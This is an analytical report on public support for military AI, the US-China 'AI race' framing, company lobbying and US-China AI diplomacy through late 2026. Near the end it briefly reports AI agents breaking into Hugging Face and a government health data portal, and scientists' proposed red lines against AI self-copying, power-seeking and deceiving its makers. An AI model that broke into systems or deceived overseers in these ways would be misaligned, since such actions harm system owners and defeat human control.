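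The researchers then examined which attitudes predicted average support for the six uses. The table shows how much higher support was for each additional point on a seven-point attitude scale, with the other attitudes, age, gender and education held constant.

| Attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| Seeing AI as beneficial | 0.45 |
| Hawkishness (readiness to use military force) | 0.17 |
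| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 |
| Seeing AI as risky | 0.10 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomous weapons | −0.01 (not clearly different from zero) |

Someone three points more hawkish than another person would be about half a point more supportive on average. Hawkishness is related to nationalism but differs from it. The scale includes statements about needing a strong military and using force to stop expansionist states, and a person can agree with both without thinking their country is superior.

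People who believe that international rules keep the peace were more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected them to see less need for it. Some may think that democracies need advanced weapons to defend the rules against countries that break them. If so, people who have confidence in international institutions would not necessarily support limits on military AI.

People who saw AI as risky also tended to be more supportive, again contrary to expectations. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own military to have it before an enemy does, and that some people simply regard AI as powerful, for good and ill. The habit of agreeing with survey statements could also contribute to this link and the one with confidence in the international order. It explains the link with hawkishness somewhat less well, because that scale includes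 one statement where agreement indicates less hawkishness.

Moral opposition to autonomous weapons predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon but made almost no difference to average support across all six uses. People can object to machines that kill on their own and still accept AI that suggests evacuation routes.

Nationality explained only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and the measured attitudes and background characteristics accounted for almost half of that. Two people from the same country therefore typically differ far more in their support than the average German and the average American do. The 5 percent is approximate because respondents in different countries did not use the combined scale in exactly the same way.

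In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries studied, including Taiwan and the United States. Americans who trusted their own country more to behave responsibly in the world were more supportive, by 0.06 points for each additional point of trust. This analysis was not planned in advance, and the effects are small. Still, the results count against fear of China being the main reason Americans accept military AI, because those who distrusted China most were not the most supportive.

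## How officials and companies describe a rival country's AI programme

Most people learn about a rival country's AI programme from officials, companies and journalists, whose descriptions may reflect national feeling, commercial interest or real information. American politicians and executives have described AI as a race with China since about 2017. Chinese leaders speak of national renewal at home and of shared benefit abroad. The experiments covered earlier do not show how much such language changes public opinion, but governments and companies have used it to justify chip controls, military contracts and opposition to safety rules.

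### How the race frame entered American policy

In 2017, China's State Council announced that the country should become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the source of American fears of losing. By October 2018, *Wired* magazine was writing about an "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications that discuss the phrase. It explains that "cold war" and "arms race" present the other country as more than a competitor: a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures.

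The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, took up this view in its 2021 report. The commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It recommended spending five times as much on military AI and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to both advanced chips and that equipment. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the restrictions, had worked on the commission.

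Biden's advisers became more worried after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Many came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people at most mental work, might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a permanent advantage, which would make coming second almost as bad as not competing.

President Trump's administration continued to describe AI development as a race but defined winning differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the plan, the administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the military. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, defined winning as the world using American technology.

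Both administrations believed the United States was in a race with China, but they drew opposite conclusions about chips. Biden's officials withheld them to slow China down, while Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

### What companies asked for

Companies have used the race to argue for many different policies. The table combines examples from Transformer and the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies.

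| Who | Argument about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 and 2019 | Breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies | No break-up |
| US Chamber of Commerce, 2022 | A federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive in the race | Fewer limits on using data |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
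| Scale AI, January 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | Government action on the company's five-point plan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over Chinese "autocratic" AI | More data centres, government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

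The last two rows are the best evidence that commercial interest shapes how companies invoke the AI race. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them. But Anthropic's leaders may also sincerely fear what an authoritarian state would do with advanced AI, even if that argument also helps their business. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the organizations it says shaped Biden's policy.

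Some company arguments also misdescribed China. AI Now points out that when American lobbyists warned that antitrust laws would help Chinese rivals, Chinese authorities were acting against their own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent. China has also passed data protection laws, although the state may not enforce them or limit its own surveillance. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has said that Chinese users are more willing to trade privacy for convenience or security, which turns a claim about culture into an argument about competition. The elite Chinese students surveyed in 2024 don't fit that description well, since the AI risk they most often ranked first was surveillance and loss of privacy.

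### When the companies asked to slow down

Company lobbying does not seem to be all that sustains the race frame, since Trump kept using it in September 2026 after prominent AI executives backed a slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, when asked about the proposal the next day, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". In the same remarks, he called the United States the most sophisticated country in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

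On 14 September, Trump went further and called the warnings "a hoax", The Straits Times reports. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that he also alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said China would benefit most from it. Sacks accused the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. The government was using the argument about a race with China against some of the companies that had promoted it.

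The episode does not rule out commercial influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still dismissed AI risks as overblown, and investors in data centres also had money at stake. Trump may simply have believed that a lead in AI brings military and economic power. His boast about sophistication is nationalist in the sense used here, but it may not have caused the policy. In November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "Americans invented" superintelligence and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

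The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that calls to slow down directly conflict with calls to win the race, because slowing down requires collective restraint and winning requires speed. Many politicians want both. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked for "some guardrails" in September but also said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. He did not explain which should take priority if a safety rule slowed American companies, and polls on AI and China often leave the same question unanswered.

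### How common the race frame is in the news

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI: competition between countries, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition, or the race frame, was the most common overall, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. General news outlets had converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets had become more varied in how they described AI.

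However, more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames. Many were ordinary financial reports. If the share was similar in 2020, the competition frame appeared in roughly one article in forty. Readers could still have seen it often, because a search counts a front-page story and a brief market report equally.

No comparable count appears to exist for later years, so it is unclear whether journalists described AI as a race more often after ChatGPT, the chip controls or DeepSeek. The prominence of race language in political speeches does not settle this, because journalists may quote a politician who talks about a race without describing AI that way themselves.

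### How China describes its own programme and America's

China's 2017 AI plan had openly nationalist aims. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the State Council linked AI to national defence, competitiveness and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the Communist Party's term for restoring China to a leading place in the world after a century of foreign domination. Chinese citizens can therefore see progress in AI as a way to repair a national humiliation as well as to raise incomes.

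The American chip controls also gave Chinese leaders a practical reason to seek independence. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Party's Politburo that China should pursue self-reliance in AI. The United States has since allowed some chip sales under conditions that include routing the chips through the United States for testing. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden "backdoors". A buyer could have these fears without any national feeling.

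DeepSeek's success made self-reliance a source of pride. In January 2025, Feng Ji, whose studio made the Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek might be an achievement that affects the nation's destiny. Some of the Shanghai users interviewed around the same time expressed similar pride in more everyday terms. In Made in China Journal's *Easting the West*, the political scientist Chenchen Zhang says that Chinese techno-nationalists care less about defending traditional values than about defending scientific modernity. This may help explain why optimism about AI can be part of national pride in China.

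Xi presents AI to foreign audiences as a shared project. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" but a "symphony of international cooperation", and offered to help developing countries build their own systems. China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate in September by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

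This language doesn't show that Chinese leaders put humanity before the nation, because open technology and help for poorer countries also win China customers and allies. China also depends on foreign chips, so it benefits when other countries keep their markets open. Chinese commentators also describe AI as a contest. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators portrayed Washington as fearing that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

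Ordinary Chinese people sometimes describe the American programme as a folly rather than a threat. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, social media users shared parodies comparing Trump's AI campaign to the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous drive to industrialize. One spoof poster denounced the "Great AI Bubble", according to The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US’ AI boom* (2026). The newspaper notes that China also has a surplus of data centres, so the jokes apply there too. The parodies suggest that official statements may be a poor guide to what the public thinks.

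### Does China think it is in a race?

AI+, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, focuses on economic growth and an ageing population and does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 refers to AGI only cautiously. Transformer also reports that the government has not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require.

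These facts count against the idea that the Chinese state is racing American laboratories to the same goal. But China may still pose a military challenge. He and Heeks cite the Chinese army's plans for "intelligentized warfare" and Chinese military experts who call AI a focus of competition between great powers. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have also said they want to build AGI.

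Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has other objections to describing AI development as a race. *Beyond the AI Race* argues first that AI depends on international research, supply chains and open software, so one country's progress is not simply another's loss. Second, a race rewards speed and makes it politically risky to share safety information. Third, each side starts to see the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao thinks this could be especially dangerous if an AI system fails in a way that looks like a deliberate attack, because the other side might have little time to find out what happened.

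Xiao recommends limited cooperation, in which the two countries would keep competing over what AI can do but would exchange methods for evaluating safety, agree on the meaning of technical terms and set up a way to communicate about incidents. The essay offers no measurements, and its conclusion is close to the Chinese government's position. American race rhetoric may nevertheless be hurting advocates of safety rules inside China. An American researcher told Transformer that a participant at a Shanghai conference said the opening line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for these advocates to make their case. This is a single recollection, but it shows how talk of a race in one country could encourage the same talk in the other.

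### Do national narratives produce different rules?

The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to national narratives, meaning shared stories, rooted in history, about who a people are and what their government should do about technology. On this account, these stories influence which benefits and harms officials notice, and therefore which rules seem natural to them. The resulting rules clash and make international agreement harder.

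Causation could also run the other way, with a government choosing a policy for economic reasons and then telling a national story that makes it attractive. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) shows why this is difficult to settle. It reconstructs the narratives of the same three powers from government documents and strategy papers, and finds the United States and China heading for a more intense race while the EU stands outside it and tries to lead on norms and standards. But officials write such documents partly to explain their policies, so the narratives and policies will tend to match regardless of which came first.

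Chinese leaders spoke of national rejuvenation through AI five years before the American chip controls, so the controls did not create that narrative, though they probably made self-reliance more urgent. American talk of a race also came years before the AI Action Plan. A narrative that precedes a policy could have influenced it, but a third factor, such as China's growing power, could have produced both.

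Policies have also changed while the national story stayed the same. Biden and Trump both wanted to beat China, yet they disagreed about chips and safety rules. Californians live with the same national story as other Americans, but their legislature passed a bill on AI safety testing in 2024, which the governor vetoed. Narratives can also change quickly. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023) identified six common narratives in the AI policies of 33 countries, and their prominence varied over time and between countries. Officials seem to choose among several available stories.

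Material interests would produce much the same differences between the three powers. The United States has the leading AI companies and so the most to lose from limits on them. The EU has fewer such companies and can gain influence by writing rules that foreign firms must follow. Researchers would need cases where interests and narratives favour different policies, or private records of how officials reached a decision, to separate the two explanations. On present evidence, a narrative probably makes some policies easier to defend but does not determine which one a government adopts.

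Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues suggest that the desire for status may drive some of the competition. This resembles social identity theory's claim that people want their group to compare well with others. A government that mainly wants status would probably care about being first even where the lead has no military or economic use.

### Yellow Techno-Peril

McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that American rhetoric about an AI race with China draws on prejudice in two ways. Speakers revive the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which the United States and China are separate and opposed cultures. On this view, the conflict comes from the cultures themselves, so no agreement between the governments can end it. Speakers also reuse older stereotypes of East Asians. One is the "Yellow Peril", a nineteenth-century image of Asian masses overrunning the West. Another is techno-Orientalism,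 which portrays Asians as technologically advanced but cold and machine-like.

An essay from the AI Now Institute similarly argues that the 2021 commission's report treats a conflict of civilizations as inevitable and just. The essay calls concern about Chinese state surveillance "urgent and necessary", but objects to how the commission explained the danger.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether anti-Asian images shape how Americans see a rival's abilities. In the 1980s, Americans feared that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would put it ahead in AI, although Japan was a democracy and an ally. This suggests that an Asian country can alarm Americans without threatening them militarily. But He and Heeks note that Americans also exaggerated Soviet strength during the Cold War, imagining a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that didn't exist. Americans can evidently exaggerate a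 rival's abilities without anti-Asian images.

### The China Initiative and its effects

McInerney's main practical example is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that began in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and technology theft. Critics said it singled out scientists because of their ethnicity. Prosecutors dropped their case against the engineer Gang Chen in January 2022, after 371 days. Another scientist, Anming Hu, was acquitted in 2021 because prosecutors could not show he had misled NASA. The Justice Department ended the programme in 2022.

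Samson (2026) reports in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021, and says that the initiative accelerated these departures. The two figures cannot show this by themselves, because the period includes eight years before the initiative began, as well as the pandemic and a large expansion of Chinese research funding. Estimating the initiative's effect would require yearly numbers and a comparison with scientists from other countries.

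*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence of fear, from a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American institutions conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high for the whole group. The survey also covered many fields, and its results cannot be attributed to talk about AI.

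The initiative concerned espionage in general, and anxiety about China could have produced both the prosecutions and the AI race rhetoric. The case shows that suspicion of a rival country can harm people associated with that country, but it doesn't show that race rhetoric caused the harm.

In January 2026, members of the House withdrew a proposal to bring back the China Initiative after 82 groups supported a letter against it. By June, lawyers and activists were describing a "China Initiative 2.0", according to Seth's *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (2026). Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor, said that scrutiny of researchers with links to China had risen sharply but that most investigations had not led to charges, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. One researcher who was charged pleaded guilty in a case about smuggling bacteria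 samples.

### Separating prejudice from concern about a state

A person can worry about the Chinese government's conduct without disliking Chinese people. China uses AI for surveillance, and its army is preparing to use AI in war. Barnes, Mickle and colleagues report in *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* that American officials have circulated intelligence that China's main spy agency recruited a businesswoman to learn about Nvidia's chips from its chief executive. Nvidia and China deny wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, it is a good reason to be suspicious of this kind of contact, but not of an unrelated physicist with a Chinese surname.

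Concern about the state can turn into hostility toward people. Peng et al. (2026) discuss a social media post in which a self-identified Chinese immigrant called for the deportation of Chinese immigrants who seem to support the Communist Party. A speaker's background therefore does not settle whether a statement is prejudiced. Such hostility may be fairly common. In a survey cited by NextShark, one in five American adults saw Chinese Americans as a threat to society.

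The ethnicity of those prosecuted is also weak evidence of prejudice on its own. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90 percent of those charged under the China Initiative were of Chinese heritage. Prejudice could produce that figure, but so could the Chinese government recruiting mostly people of Chinese heritage. A better test would compare people suspected of the same conduct. If prosecutors charged scientists of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence, those cases should have failed more often than similar cases against others.

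An experiment could better separate the two motives. Researchers would describe a scientist to participants, randomly varying the scientist's name and conduct, and ask whether the university should investigate. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Scientist's name | Hid funding from a Chinese military university | An audit found no undisclosed funding |
|---|---|---|
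| Wei Chen | 70% want an investigation | 30% want an investigation |
| David Miller | 70% want an investigation | 10% want an investigation |

Here, hiding the funding raises support for an investigation by 60 points in Miller's case, which reflects concern about conduct. The 20-point gap between Chen and Miller after a clean audit reflects suspicion based on the name. A poll about Chen alone would mix the two motives together.

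The same method could test attitudes to AI programmes. Participants would read about an identical surveillance system or military project in China, Russia or Japan. If their concern depended on what the government did, they should judge the three countries similarly and worry less once inspectors confirmed that a project had stopped. If they still worried more about China, the difference could reflect China's greater power rather than prejudice. Researchers would have to describe countries of equal strength to rule out that explanation.

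## Whether identity or interest explains what states do

An experiment can show whether people distrust a rival's AI programme because of prejudice or because of what its government does, but not why two governments sign or refuse an agreement. Researchers measure identification and identity fusion in individuals, and a state has no personal self that could feel at one with a group. If national identity affects a state's decisions on AI, it does so through leaders' own beliefs, public pressure on them, or official doctrine.

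### Three routes from persons to states

A leader who thinks the nation is superior may reject a deal that treats a rival as an equal. Researchers can rarely test leaders, so they infer their beliefs from speeches, private records and memoirs. A speech may only show what the audience wanted to hear. Leaders don't seem to have an entirely different psychology from other people, though. In a 2022 review of experiments that included both political elites and ordinary citizens, Joshua Kertzer found that the two groups mostly responded in similar ways.

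Leaders also act on beliefs that turn out to be wrong. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack a rival out of fear that AI will soon let the rival disarm it, even if no AI could do so. That fear could come from an enemy image of the rival, but also from a bad intelligence report.

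Public pressure can stop a president from making an agreement he or she favours, if voters would see it as a surrender. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they have to think about nationalist anger. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Chinese leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests in order to convince foreign governments that compromise would be too risky for them at home.

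Official doctrine is the set of goals and stories that a government writes into its strategies, laws and schoolbooks. A civil servant with little national pride may still have to carry out a plan for "national rejuvenation" or "global dominance". Doctrine can therefore keep identity in policy after the people who wrote it have left, although they may have chosen the words for reasons of power.

Some scholars think identity explains little of what states do, even indirectly. As He and Heeks point out, neorealists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power, tend to see the rivalry between the United States and China as the inevitable result of a shifting balance of power.

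### An experiment with Israeli legislators

The route through public pressure has been the easiest to test. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a military crisis and randomly varied the information each received about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it. They also believed that going against public opinion would be politically very damaging.

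Without random assignment, this result would be hard to interpret, because leaders and voters often agree for other reasons. Both may be reacting to the same attack, or the leaders may have persuaded the voters.

Voters can also affect policy by choosing who governs. In separate experiments, Tomz and colleagues asked Israeli and American citizens to evaluate parties or candidates that differed at random in many ways. Security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than characteristics such as gender or experience.

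These results probably overstate how much pressure leaders feel about AI agreements. War is a central issue in Israeli elections, while few people anywhere base their vote on AI. A hypothetical crisis also leaves out the advisers, allies and coalition partners who would influence a real decision.

Even when a leader responds to public opinion, only part of any change in national feeling affects policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of strongly nationalist citizens rises from 30 to 50 percent, and they are 15 percentage points less likely than others to support an AI agreement. Overall support falls by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. If every 10-point fall in support makes the leader 5 points less likely to sign, the chance of an agreement falls by 1.5 points. Real effects multiply in the same way, so a clear difference between individuals can lead to only a very small difference between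 states.

### What each explanation predicts

Interest here means the security, wealth and power that leaders expect their state to gain or lose. Explanations based on identity and on interest differ on when rivals agree, what they agree on and how they describe the agreement.

| Question | If identity matters more | If interest matters more |
|---|---|---|
| When do rivals agree? | After they stop seeing each other as enemies, or when a deal confirms their standing | When both face a loss that neither can prevent alone, even if they remain hostile |
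| On what? | Matters where neither side appears to lose to the other | Matters where both gain and cheating is pointless or easy to detect |
| How do they describe it? | Each insists on its own terms and presents the deal as a national success | Each accepts flexible wording but bargains hard over obligations |

Neither identity nor interest is a conclusive explanation. A leader who cares only about power may present a deal as a national success to win votes. And interest can explain almost any outcome if the analyst decides afterwards what the interest was. Greminger thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals together, and cites the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation, on which states with very different worldviews cooperated. But identity can affect which threats people notice.

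### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks before the statement had gone badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a large American delegation travelled to Switzerland earlier that year hoping to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. According to four attendees, the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

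This resembles reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. But the United States had cut China off from advanced chips less than two years earlier, so Chinese officials had reason to suspect that another American proposal might be meant to hold their country back, even if they didn't see the United States as an enemy.

Interest explains the agreement itself better than identity does. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries, and neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to launch. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping that decision under human control. The two leaders therefore gave up little by making the promise, and they made it while their governments remained rivals in almost everything else.

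The statement is a weak test because it required so little of either side. The identity explanation also allows for a pledge in which neither side appears to lose. Interest doesn't explain the timing well, since an accidental war would have been just as harmful to China in May, when the talks in Switzerland failed. Xi may have wanted to end his dealings with Biden on good terms, or Chinese officials may have needed time to study the proposal.

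The leaders also spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the pledge does not rule out AI that analyses radar signals or recommends targets to the people who decide. Some descriptions of the pledge are broader. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

### The refusal to sign in Paris, 2025

In February 2025, France and India led an AI summit in Paris that ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China and dozens of other countries signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

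Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also promised that the United States would remain the leader in AI. The British government gave a different reason. It agreed with much of the text but said the document lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

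The change in the American position points to leaders' beliefs and party politics more than to national identity or competitive position, though both of those also seem to fit. Vance's speech expressed pride in American leadership, and a country with the leading AI companies has the most to lose from common limits. But the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, along with Britain and China. It led in AI then too, and its national identity cannot have changed much in 15 months. The most obvious change was the government. A new president had taken office with a different view of regulation, and he was dismantling policies at home that were associated with words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable".

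The British refusal is harder to explain. Britain had also changed government since Bletchley, but the new government had promised to regulate the most powerful AI models. Critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington. That would be a motive of interest, since Britain hoped for American investment and feared American tariffs. The government denied this. Its stated objection is consistent with its decision, three days after the summit ended, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but it could also have adopted the new emphasis to please Washington.

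Public pressure does not explain the British decision. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment ten months later, British respondents had the strongest preference for safety of the seven publics studied and a mild preference for international rules. But a Briton who wanted safety could also have thought the declaration too weak to sign. The refusal is therefore not clear evidence that Britain rejected safety, and it is even weaker evidence that Britain did so out of national pride.

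### The incident channel and its two names, 2026

The Trump administration at first had little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China, according to Sullivan. The Los Angeles Times reports that this changed in spring 2026, after officials in both capitals became alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into government and financial computer systems. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. In *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*, Gong (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who called the two countries the "two leading AI powers", a phrase that put China on a level with the United States.

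The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical.

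| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further, saying the leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American choice of term, but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. China kept the old name in its own text.

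The two names are better evidence of one president's taste than of a clash between national identities, although they seem to fit the prediction that rivals motivated by identity will insist on their own terms. Trump ordered the change for all official American communications on 22 September, the day before Xi's visit began, so the White House would presumably have used "SI" in an agreement with Canada too. China kept the term that nearly everyone else uses. The different names also didn't prevent an agreement on substance, as we would expect if both governments cared more about the channel than about its name.

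Other descriptions suggest that each side was addressing its own audience. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) opens with "Delivering for Americans". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesman also spoke of fairness and reciprocity, but added "respect" and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. China's position fits both identity and interest, because a country that wants recognition as a great power would ask for respect, and one that can count on many friendly votes in the United Nations would prefer to settle matters there.

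Interest explains the timing well. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a runaway American agent entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. Both governments would gain from being able to talk immediately, even if they dislike each other.

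But the interest explanation is also hard to test here, because a lead in AI could make a state either more or less willing to cooperate, and an analyst can choose whichever effect fits after the fact. Lundgren and Tallberg suggested that leading in AI makes a public less willing to accept international limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP almost the opposite about Trump, whose confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. Both ideas are plausible, since a leading country has more to lose from real limits but risks less by talking.

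### What followed by December

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. It was unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

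On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be. Days earlier, he had rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no contradiction, because an arrangement between two leaders gives no international body power over the United States. If so, nationalism affected which form of cooperation he would accept but did not rule cooperation out.

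Public pressure may have pushed Trump toward guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that a growing number of technology outages had put him under strain and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. It also reports that midterm voters from both parties had opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres. If these voters influenced him, it was because of problems at home, not because they felt differently about China.

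Personal warmth between the leaders is another possible cause. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug, and Trump called him a friend. Yet on 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says the hospitality was meant to prevent further export controls. If she is right, the warmth was a tactic that served China's interests, not a sign that the leaders had come to see each other differently.

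It is too early to say how much either side has given up. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The incident channel also needs a definition of "incident". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Accepting those obligations would be better evidence of a government's motives than any name or press release. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

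### Scientists who signed together

Scientists from China and Western countries have agreed on more demanding statements than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought leading researchers together near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

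In Beijing, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One would forbid systems to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Others would forbid them to seek power, deceive their makers, carry out serious cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on how countries could verify one another's safety claims.

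Self-categorization theory can explain the agreement through identity, because discussing how to control AI may lead participants to think and act as scientists first and as Chinese or Americans second. Knowledge could also explain it, since people who understand a technology may reach similar conclusions about its dangers whatever group they identify with.

A third explanation is interest. The signatories asked governments and companies to accept limits, but would bear little of the burden themselves. They didn't have to protect a trade negotiation or answer to voters. A better test would be whether the same people still agreed on a subject that divides their countries, such as chip controls.

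The dialogues also provide little evidence about scientists in general. The organizers invited people willing to discuss severe risks, and those who disagreed with a statement could decline to sign. Chinese participants may have needed at least tacit official approval. Some of them advise their government, so the meetings may have given officials ideas, or participants may have supported positions that officials already found acceptable. The request for joint emergency planning came two years before the incident channel, but no public record shows that one led to the other.

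### The missile treaty of 1987

An older agreement between rivals is much better documented, though scholars still disagree about its causes. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so a Soviet leader who judged the deal by relative numbers would have refused it.

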